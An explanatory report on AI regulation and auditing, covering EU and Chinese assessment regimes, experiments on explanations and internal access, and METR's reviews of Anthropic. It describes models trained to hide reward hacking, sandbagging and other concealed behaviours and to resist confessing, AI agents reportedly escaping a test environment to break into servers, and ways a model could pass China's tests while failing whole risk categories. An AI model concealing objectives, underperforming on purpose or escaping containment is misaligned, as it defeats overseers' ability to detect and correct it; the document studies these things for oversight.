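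Notified bodies do need supervision, but that doesn't mean the CV company can do without a notified body. Self-declaration works best when faults come to light and lead to penalties. People notice when a toaster is faulty, but a rejected applicant can rarely tell that software ranked her unfairly, so complaints will reveal few bad CV tools. The Omnibus refers to delays in setting up national authorities. Unless these authorities examine some companies' documentation without waiting for a complaint, self-assessment will probably be too weak for hiring software.

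Critics on the other side say the procedure costs too much. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the cost at up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized business. Most of the difference comes from setting up a quality management system. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study replied that this expense applies only to companies without such a system. A start-up with one product may well have to pay it, though.

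All these figures are forecasts based on the 2021 draft, and nobody has yet measured the cost of a completed assessment. The EU conceded in the Omnibus that the burden was "heavier than expected", but blamed late standards and slow national preparations, not the requirements themselves. It also let smaller companies use simplified documentation and, in many cases, a simpler quality management system. If the EU's explanation is right, finished standards would save the CV company more than a weaker assessment would, because it could stop paying lawyers to interpret the word "appropriate".

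## China's security assessment and filing of generative AI services

In China, a company that offers a chatbot or image generator to the public usually has to test it against an official list of risks and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The company does the testing itself, as makers of hiring software do under the EU AI Act, but it also has to submit its test report to the authorities. The process is officially a filing, though companies and journalists often call it an approval.

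### Who has to file, and where

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. AGORA (2023), an archive of AI laws, has an English copy. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is vague, but a chatbot that anyone in mainland China can use would easily fit it. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a bank's internal assistant needs no filing.

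If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that breaks the rules faces a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem. The authorities can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct it or the case is serious. For services from abroad, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which presumably include blocking.

Some companies can use a simpler procedure called registration. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on recent filings, the CAC's local office registers an app if it directly calls a model that someone else has already filed, for instance through a programming interface. Other providers also apply through the local office, but the national CAC completes the filing. A travel company that adds a filed chatbot to its booking app would use registration.

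The Interim Measures set no deadline for either procedure. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which Article 17 of the Measures refers to, give the authorities 30 working days to accept or reject an algorithm filing. But the CAC keeps a separate list for generative AI services, and providers can't count on the same deadline for that list.

### What the provider submits

The national committee for cybersecurity standards published the first detailed requirements, TC260-003, in February 2024. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, describes them as the standard for the Article 17 assessment. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire a third party, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation by CSET at Georgetown University. Either way, the provider records whether the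 service meets each requirement and submits a report with supporting evidence when it files.

An in-house report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. The legal representative can sign twice, so two people are enough. If a service misses a requirement, the provider can show that another measure works equally well or describe how it plans to meet the requirement later. The report then concludes that the service partially meets the requirements. The document doesn't specify whether the CAC accepts such a report.

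GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on TC260-003, took effect in November 2025. CSET published a translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. The "T" in its number means it is recommended, and most of its pass marks are now in an appendix "for reference". But its introduction lists supporting the filing process as one of its purposes, so a provider would be unwise to ignore the pass marks.

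### The tests and their pass marks

The provider first has to prepare its own test materials:

- a library of at least 10,000 keywords for spotting forbidden content, updated weekly
- a bank of at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks on the official list
- at least 500 questions that the model must refuse to answer
- at least 500 questions that it must not refuse

It should update the first two question sets at least once a month. It then runs these tests:

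| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
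| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

With 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 90%, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass. Those answers can be concentrated in a few areas, because the pass mark applies to the whole sample and not to each risk. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on the promotion of terrorism, the required minimum. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. If the model answers all 25 unacceptably and everything else acceptably, it scores 97.5%. It could fail four risks of this size completely and still pass.

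The refusal test might not catch this either. If 20 of the 500 questions in that bank are about terrorism, which is again the minimum, a sample of 300 will contain about 12. The model can answer up to 15 of the 300 and still pass, so it could answer all 12 terrorism questions.

Nothing in the standard stops a provider that narrowly fails from drawing another random sample of questions and trying again. A model that gives unacceptable answers to 11% of a 2,000-question bank has roughly a 9% chance of passing on any one random sample of 1,000.

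Users should see far fewer bad answers than these figures suggest. The questions are designed to provoke bad answers, and the 90% applies to the model's raw output, before any filters in the finished service that may catch some of its mistakes.

The questions that a model must not refuse cover subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Like the second limit in the hospital test, this requirement keeps a model from passing by refusing everything sensitive.

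### Political content and severe risks

The standard divides its 31 risks into five groups. The last column adds up the minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or health | 450 |
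| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright or trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly inaccurate or useless medical information | 40 |

The refusal test has to cover only the first two groups, which account for 850 of the 1,130 required questions. The provider can choose the subjects of the other 870 questions in its bank.

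Much of this would be uncontroversial elsewhere, such as testing whether a chatbot promotes terrorism or leaks private data. But the first group also includes "harming the national image", with no exception for accurate criticism. Zou and Zhang, legal scholars in Sydney and Beijing, find that the Interim Measures are particularly concerned with the safety and security of information content. The tests fit that description. They combine ordinary product safety with political censorship, and a provider has to do well on both to pass.

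None of the 31 risks specifically concerns weapons, hacking or a model that escapes its operators' control. An assessor could count instructions for making nerve gas as a danger to national security or to someone's health, but no test measures how much a model could help an attacker. The American and British governments do check for such abilities in their voluntary tests of frontier models. China's tests also cover only the content that a model generates, so an AI agent that deleted a company's files while generating acceptable text could pass.

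TC260-003 told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI for malware or for biological and chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard drops the passage. The new standard does require some protection against attacks on the model, including regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

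After an important update, the provider must repeat its own safety assessment. Article 17 also requires it to update its filing when necessary, but this seems to happen rarely. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded 133 new filings and one change to an existing filing. AI companies update their models often, so either most updates don't count as changes or providers aren't reporting them.

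### What users and inspectors can learn

A provider must tell the public who its service is for and what uses it suits. It must also tell users about the service's limits and the personal information it collects, and summarize the models and algorithms it uses. According to the CAC's notice, an app already on the market should display the name and filing or registration number of the model behind it. A user who finds no number on a Chinese chatbot therefore has a better reason to complain than a New York job applicant who finds no audit.

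These are all transparency duties. Neither the Interim Measures nor the standard requires a provider to explain to a user why the model gave a particular answer. Providers of recommendation algorithms face a slightly stronger rule, because they have to explain the basic logic of their recommendations and let users switch off personalisation (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules).

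Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, inspectors can require a provider to explain its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and to give technical help. This could support a much deeper check than the provider's report, though the article doesn't specifically mention access to the model's internals.

For human oversight, the standard mainly requires providers to employ monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service. These staff follow government policy, analyse complaints and help to improve the service's answers. The assessor interviews them to see whether they understand their duties, and looks for records of improvements. These checks are better than only confirming that the staff exist, but they don't measure how many bad answers the staff miss.

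### Filings and new rules in 2026

By 31 October 2026, providers had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Providers completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446).

The main new rules concern AI that imitates people. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (Jia and Long, 2026) describes the draft of December 2025, which covered services, such as AI companions, that simulate a human personality, way of thinking and style of communication to interact emotionally with users. The CAC and four other departments announced the final measures in April 2026. According to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), they bar providers from giving users' interaction data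 to third parties and set security requirements for every stage from launch to closure. The measures took effect in July, and the filings completed in September and October included one such service.

The CAC now also gives separate figures for filings of generative AI that runs on a phone. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports seven of these filings in July and August, and providers completed three more in the following two months. Under the 2025 standard, the phone itself has to check the model's output against a keyword library and keep safety logs, because the provider can't filter answers on its own servers.

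Enforcement extends well beyond the services on the filing lists. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products by July. That is over six times the number of filed and registered services. The figure covers violations in general, so it doesn't show how many providers had failed to file.

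### Is filing a licence?

On paper, the filing is not a licence. China's Administrative Licensing Law doesn't let ministries create licences through their own rules, such as the Interim Measures. Article 23 of the Measures deals separately with permits that other laws require. Article 17 doesn't explicitly require providers to complete the filing before launch.

Chinese legal scholars were worried about the gap between the theory and practice of administrative filing before the Interim Measures existed. In a general study of such filing, *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, Wang Youhai (2023) argues that a filing should inform the authorities without prohibiting anyone from acting. But Wang also describes "filing-style licensing", in which a filing serves as a licence in practice.

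Scholars also disagree about the legal nature of a filing. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, wants to classify algorithm filing as an administrative fact, roughly an official act with no legal effect of its own, but Wang rejects that classification. The classification could affect whether a company can challenge a refusal in court. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, an article on generative AI, proposes requiring the authorities to receive the materials, review the procedure and tell applicants what is missing. This would be less demanding than judging whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable.

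Evidence about refusals is scarce because the CAC's notices cover only completed filings, not rejected ones. Xie and Zhao (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, report that a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023 and told their developers that they lacked the permits needed in China. The removals aren't direct evidence about filing, because they happened two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect and the store cited earlier rules and a licence from the industry ministry.

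Apple's experience is more relevant. Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024, but Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, reported the Chinese clearance only in July 2026. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) shows that Apple's Tim Cook also regarded it as an approval. That clearance covered iPhones. The service gained a registration for tablets and laptops in November, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026), which gives December as the planned date for the first release on iPhones. The CAC may not have caused most of the delay, since Apple reportedly also needed Baidu and Alibaba as partners. Still, Apple waited until it was on the list, even though it had a great deal to gain from launching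 earlier.

So filing probably works as an approval for any company that can't risk a conflict with the regulator, whatever its legal name. The name still matters to applicants because an authority that refuses a formal licence in China has to give its reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal, while the Interim Measures contain no such rule for filings. A general AI law could settle filing's legal status by creating a formal licence or by limiting what the CAC may review. In July 2026 the state planning agency called for faster work on such a law, according to Merits & Tree.

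## Experiments on whether explanations and internal access help auditors

China's filing rules require little explanation of outputs, but the FDA's exemption for decision support and EASA's guidance both rely partly on explanations. Regulators who ask for explanations, or for access to a model's internals, usually expect them to help people catch mistakes. Researchers have tested whether they do, in studies of ordinary users, people playing the role of auditors and, increasingly, AI systems that audit other AI systems.

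### What an explanation proves

Feature attribution, one of the most common kinds of explanation, gives each input a score for how much it contributed to an output. The heat maps on X-rays are one example. For a simpler one, take a bank that adds up points for four facts about a loan applicant and lends to anyone with at least 620 points. An applicant who is average in every respect gets 650. One way to attribute another applicant's score is:

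*contribution = points per unit × (applicant's value − average value)*

| Input | Applicant | Average | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $50,000 | 2 per $1,000 | −20 |
| Existing debt | $15,000 | $10,000 | −3 per $1,000 | −15 |
| Years in current job | 6 | 4 | 5 per year | +10 |
| Past loans repaid in her postcode | 88% | 93% | 5 per percentage point | −25 |

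The contributions add up to −50, so she scores 600 and the bank turns her down. A counterfactual explanation would instead describe a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as $10,000 more income.

The table proves that her postcode lowered her score by 25 points, but not that the bank should count postcodes. To find out whether postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, an auditor needs data on other applicants. The arithmetic is exact only because this model adds up points. Inputs to a neural network interact, so its attribution scores are approximate. Explanations can also be made to mislead, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

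### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Rudin's case for readable models assumes that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the predictions were the same for nearly all of them, so the groups differed mainly in how the model looked.

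People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no better at following the model when it was right. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the formula overloaded people with information. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out apartments with odd layouts, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. A warning about an unusual case may therefore help a user more than seeing the model. The monitor suggested for aircraft cameras follows the same idea. People who saw the formula also did better when they had to write down their own estimate first, although a similar requirement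 did not help the physicians in the experiment on diagnostic malfunctions.

These were laypeople working with a very simple model, but later research has also found little benefit from explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on classification tasks. People given an AI's advice and an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people given the advice alone by only 0.09. At that difference, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people with advice alone. The gain from adding explanations was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk. Haag found no significant difference between feature attribution, counterfactuals and explanations by example.

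Even this small gain in accuracy may not come from better oversight. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people correctly followed or rejected the AI's advice 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points more often when they had explanations. But they overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain must have come from people following good advice more often.

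More worryingly, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that written explanations persuaded people with no experience of AI about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. The explanations won over 76.7% of those who had been wrong when the AI was right, and misled 73.3% when the AI was wrong. People with AI experience were more discriminating, and the corresponding figures were 51.1% and 36.9%.

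Asking users whether they like an explanation won't reveal this problem. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated explanations as helpful, but the explanations made no measurable difference to how often participants followed wrong advice.

Explanations sometimes help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive texts. In the other, where people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations helped little because they contained little that people couldn't already see. The three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found that the benefit depends on the task. A regulator therefore can't assume an explanation that works in one clinic or office will work in another.

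### Looking for a flaw that nobody has described

Ghassemi and colleagues thought explanation methods suited auditors better than doctors, but auditors often don't know what they are looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation by deliberately building flawed models.

Researchers stamped a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of all the children who hadn't reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age from the images, and it learned to use the tag as a shortcut. On images with the tag, attribution maps highlighted it, so an auditor who already suspected the tag could confirm her suspicion. On images without it, the flawed model's maps showed no clear sign of the shortcut. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in sound models that ignored it, which would be a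 false alarm. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even for someone who knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model that recognised dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5. About half of them had trained a model themselves. With no explanation, the median rating for flawed models was 4. Explanations lowered it to 3 among people who hadn't been warned about possible flaws, so they became more cautious but did not clearly reject the models. Among people who had been warned, only one method brought the median down to 2, by measuring how much a concept that the user names, such as a stripe in the picture, affects the output.

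So these explanations were more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. The pneumonia study described earlier is a partial exception, because its researchers could read the whole model and notice the odd rule about asthma. Nobody can read a large language model that way, so auditors need other methods to find suspicious behaviour in one.

### Four levels of access

Casper and colleagues describe what an auditor can do with different kinds of access. Weights are the numbers in a model that are set during training, and activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input.

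| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The output for any input she chooses | Run test sets and search by hand or by program for failures |
| Partial internal access ("grey-box") | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use that information to guide the search |
| Full internal access ("white-box") | Weights, activations and the ability to train the model further | Search for failures much more efficiently, study how the model works, and bring out hidden abilities by retraining |
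| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, methods, the developer's own test results and technical help | Trace a fault to its source and choose tests that the developer hasn't run |

New York's hiring auditors can work from records alone, which is less than black-box access. The EU's notified bodies start with documents and data, the bottom row of the table, and get the model's parameters only as a last resort.

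The main argument for giving auditors more than query access is that no finite number of queries can prove a model doesn't have a fault, though one example is enough to prove that it does. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. With queries, an auditor can only try many conversations and report that she found no pandering. With internal access, she could check whether anything in the activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If nothing does, the chatbot can hardly be adapting to their politics. Finding no distinction would be stronger evidence, though she might have missed one because her tool wasn't good enough.

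In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur argue for query access, which they consider the minimum for an informative audit. They argue that the results of queries certainly reflect how the system behaves. Queries also carry less risk of leaking the model than deeper access does. The two papers are compatible, because setting a minimum doesn't rule out deeper access. Casper and colleagues also think developers can manage the risk of leaks, for example by letting auditors run their analyses through a controlled interface or work on the developer's premises.

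### Auditing language models with hidden behaviour

Researchers can measure how much access helps auditors by training a flaw into a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Marks and colleagues did this with a language model they trained to exploit faults in the way it was scored (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues, queries alone weren't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

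Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic built an AI investigator and gave it the same challenge, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils 'auditing agents' to test for AI misalignment* reports that the investigator found the root cause in 10–13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of several investigations.

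A single model says little about auditing in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 of them, by giving a model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only praise to Anthropic's researchers. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess. Their investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools:

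| Tools | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the first words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjustments to the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

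None of the three best tools reads the model's internals, but they need more control over its input than a public chatbot usually gives. Tools that read or change activations helped on some models. One raised the detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, though two of the helpers reached 15. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, the internal tools did worse on average than chat alone.

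The investigator sometimes ignored good evidence from a tool or followed a false lead instead. Some false leads came from the "more honest" models, which often confessed to faults they didn't have. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of their tools.

The success rates also reflect lenient scoring, because the investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. If a real auditor listed ten suspicions about a sound model, all ten would be false alarms.

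Even leaving false alarms aside, a clean report from such an auditor is fairly weak evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and the auditor finds 58% of flaws. After a clean report, the chance of a flaw is still:

*(0.20 × 0.42) ÷ (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) ≈ 10%*

The average success rate across all tools was only 22.2% on the hardest group of models, and at that rate the chance falls only to 16%.

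Being able to retrain a model may improve these odds. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a small amount of further training on a fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviours even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. Nobody has yet properly compared this method with the others, but the finding supports Casper and colleagues' view that retraining is one of the main benefits of full access.

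### Why planted flaws are easier to find

All these tests use flaws that researchers planted, and accidental flaws may leave fewer traces. Researchers usually plant a flaw by training the model intensively on a narrow subject. That subject can then appear in the model's activations even when nobody has mentioned it, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), models with a planted gender bias showed fewer signs of it when they had kept more of their original conversational quality. The same may be true of real flaws, which will often occur in models that otherwise work well.

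In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI investigator looked for odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the code's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled it.

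Karvonen and colleagues then asked a second AI to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Giving it any of three tools that read activations did not improve its predictions over the conversation alone, and the result was the same for AIs from three companies. One of the tools, which translates activations into plain text, had shown promise on planted flaws. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports a success rate of 12–15% for it in an auditing game, four to five times that of the methods it was compared with. On natural behaviour, the tool's output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never linked them.

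Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal. An auditor can find these by making the edit, and a whole investigation costs one or two dollars. Internal tools would be most valuable where no such experiment is possible, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Failure on the easier questions makes success on the harder ones less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

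### Which requirements are worth having

The right to experiment on a system looks more useful to an auditor than the right to receive explanations from it. Auditors should be able to change any input and run the system again, and to give a language model raw text outside the chat format. For high-stakes systems, they should also be able to retrain a copy. Access to activations is worth including because better tools may come, but today an audit shouldn't get much extra credit just because someone looked inside the model. Casper and colleagues are right that an audit report has to disclose the auditor's access and methods, since readers can't judge a clean result without knowing them.

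None of these experiments measured how much auditors gain from access to documents and staff. The case for that access is still strong, because it can lead auditors to suspect a problem that an explanation can then confirm. An auditor who learned that all the X-rays of younger children came from one hospital would immediately suspect the tag, and an attribution map could then show her whether the model used it.

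Users making a decision need information they don't already have, such as a warning that a case is unusual or that the system does badly on cases like it. A rejected loan applicant wants to correct a mistake or contest the decision, not supervise the model. A table showing that she lost 25 points for her postcode gives her something to contest. Experiments on accuracy have little bearing on that purpose, so they don't undermine legal duties to explain decisions to the people affected.

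A general rule requiring an explanation with every output would probably do little to help checkers or users. If a maker offers explanations as a safeguard against errors, the regulator should ask for a planted-error test like the hospital's, in which one group of users works with the explanations and another without. If the group with explanations doesn't catch more planted errors, the explanations shouldn't count as human oversight.

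## METR's reviews of Anthropic, and how much an outside review can assure

Outside reviewers of frontier AI developers mostly get whatever access they can negotiate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has repeatedly given access to METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Since October 2025, METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models, and in November 2026 it published an assessment based on the company's internal data.

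METR says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It started inside the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit at the end of 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with METR and given it access to models and free tokens, the units developers use to charge for model use. METR tests some models before release and investigates incidents. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

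### The review of the August risk report

Anthropic's second risk report came out in mid-August 2026. It has 186 pages and covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is. One section deals with automated R&D, meaning AI that does research by itself, including research on better AI. METR set out to judge whether that section's claims were sound, and Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and a good deal of other unpublished data.

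*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

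The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have assumed a bigger margin. The margin matters because Anthropic's safety framework has an early-warning threshold for acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact unpublished information from the review, though METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

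METR published this on 5 November. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not observed the required acceleration from current ones. Anthropic therefore reached much the same conclusion as METR without conceding METR's point about the July models. The filing doesn't show whether the review influenced Anthropic.

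### The November assessment

On the same day, METR published a much larger study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's time. They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

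*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes figures on training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out.

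The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen in two periods:

*acceleration = yearly growth since October 2025 ÷ yearly growth from March 2024 to October 2025*

If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the acceleration is 1.9. METR's actual results were:

| Basis | Acceleration |
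|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval in the first row accounts for chance but not for the choice of method, and the second row shows that a different method could almost eliminate the acceleration. METR suggests that the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. All the figures are for well-specified tasks, so they may not apply to messier work.

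METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

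This is a bigger loss because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, but outsiders can't now examine it. Brinsa reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought a doubling likely. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, concluded from their report and Anthropic's safety framework that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

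### Four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed their assurance levels in January 2026 so readers could tell how much an audit of a frontier developer proves. Three of the paper's many co-authors work at METR. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time | What the auditors examine | What they take on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, through tests of several versions, some internal documents and talks with key staff | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
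| 2, moderate | Months at least | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, with partial access to model internals, records of decisions and interviews across departments | That the parts they sample are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with full access to model internals and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
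| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the hardware itself, with unannounced inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company claims that its new model can't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. A level 1 auditor spends three weeks running her own tests and finds no sign of the ability, but she could easily miss it if it takes unusual skill to bring out. A level 2 auditor also reruns some of the company's tests and checks whether managers followed their own release rules, so she has a good chance of noticing if the company reported only its best results. She could still miss a second, more dangerous model that nobody mentioned. A level 3 auditor would probably find that model, because she checks how the company used its computing power, and a large training run would leave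 a gap in the records. A level 4 auditor assumes that the company is rich, determined and trying to fool her. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need level 4 audits to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

When Brundage and colleagues wrote, no one had gone beyond level 1, which some other industries wouldn't call an audit. Most outside evaluators didn't reach even that level, because they could use only the same products as ordinary customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of 2026. Levels 3 and 4 still need technology that doesn't exist, but the researchers thought both might be possible in 2027 with enough investment.

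### Where METR's reviews belong

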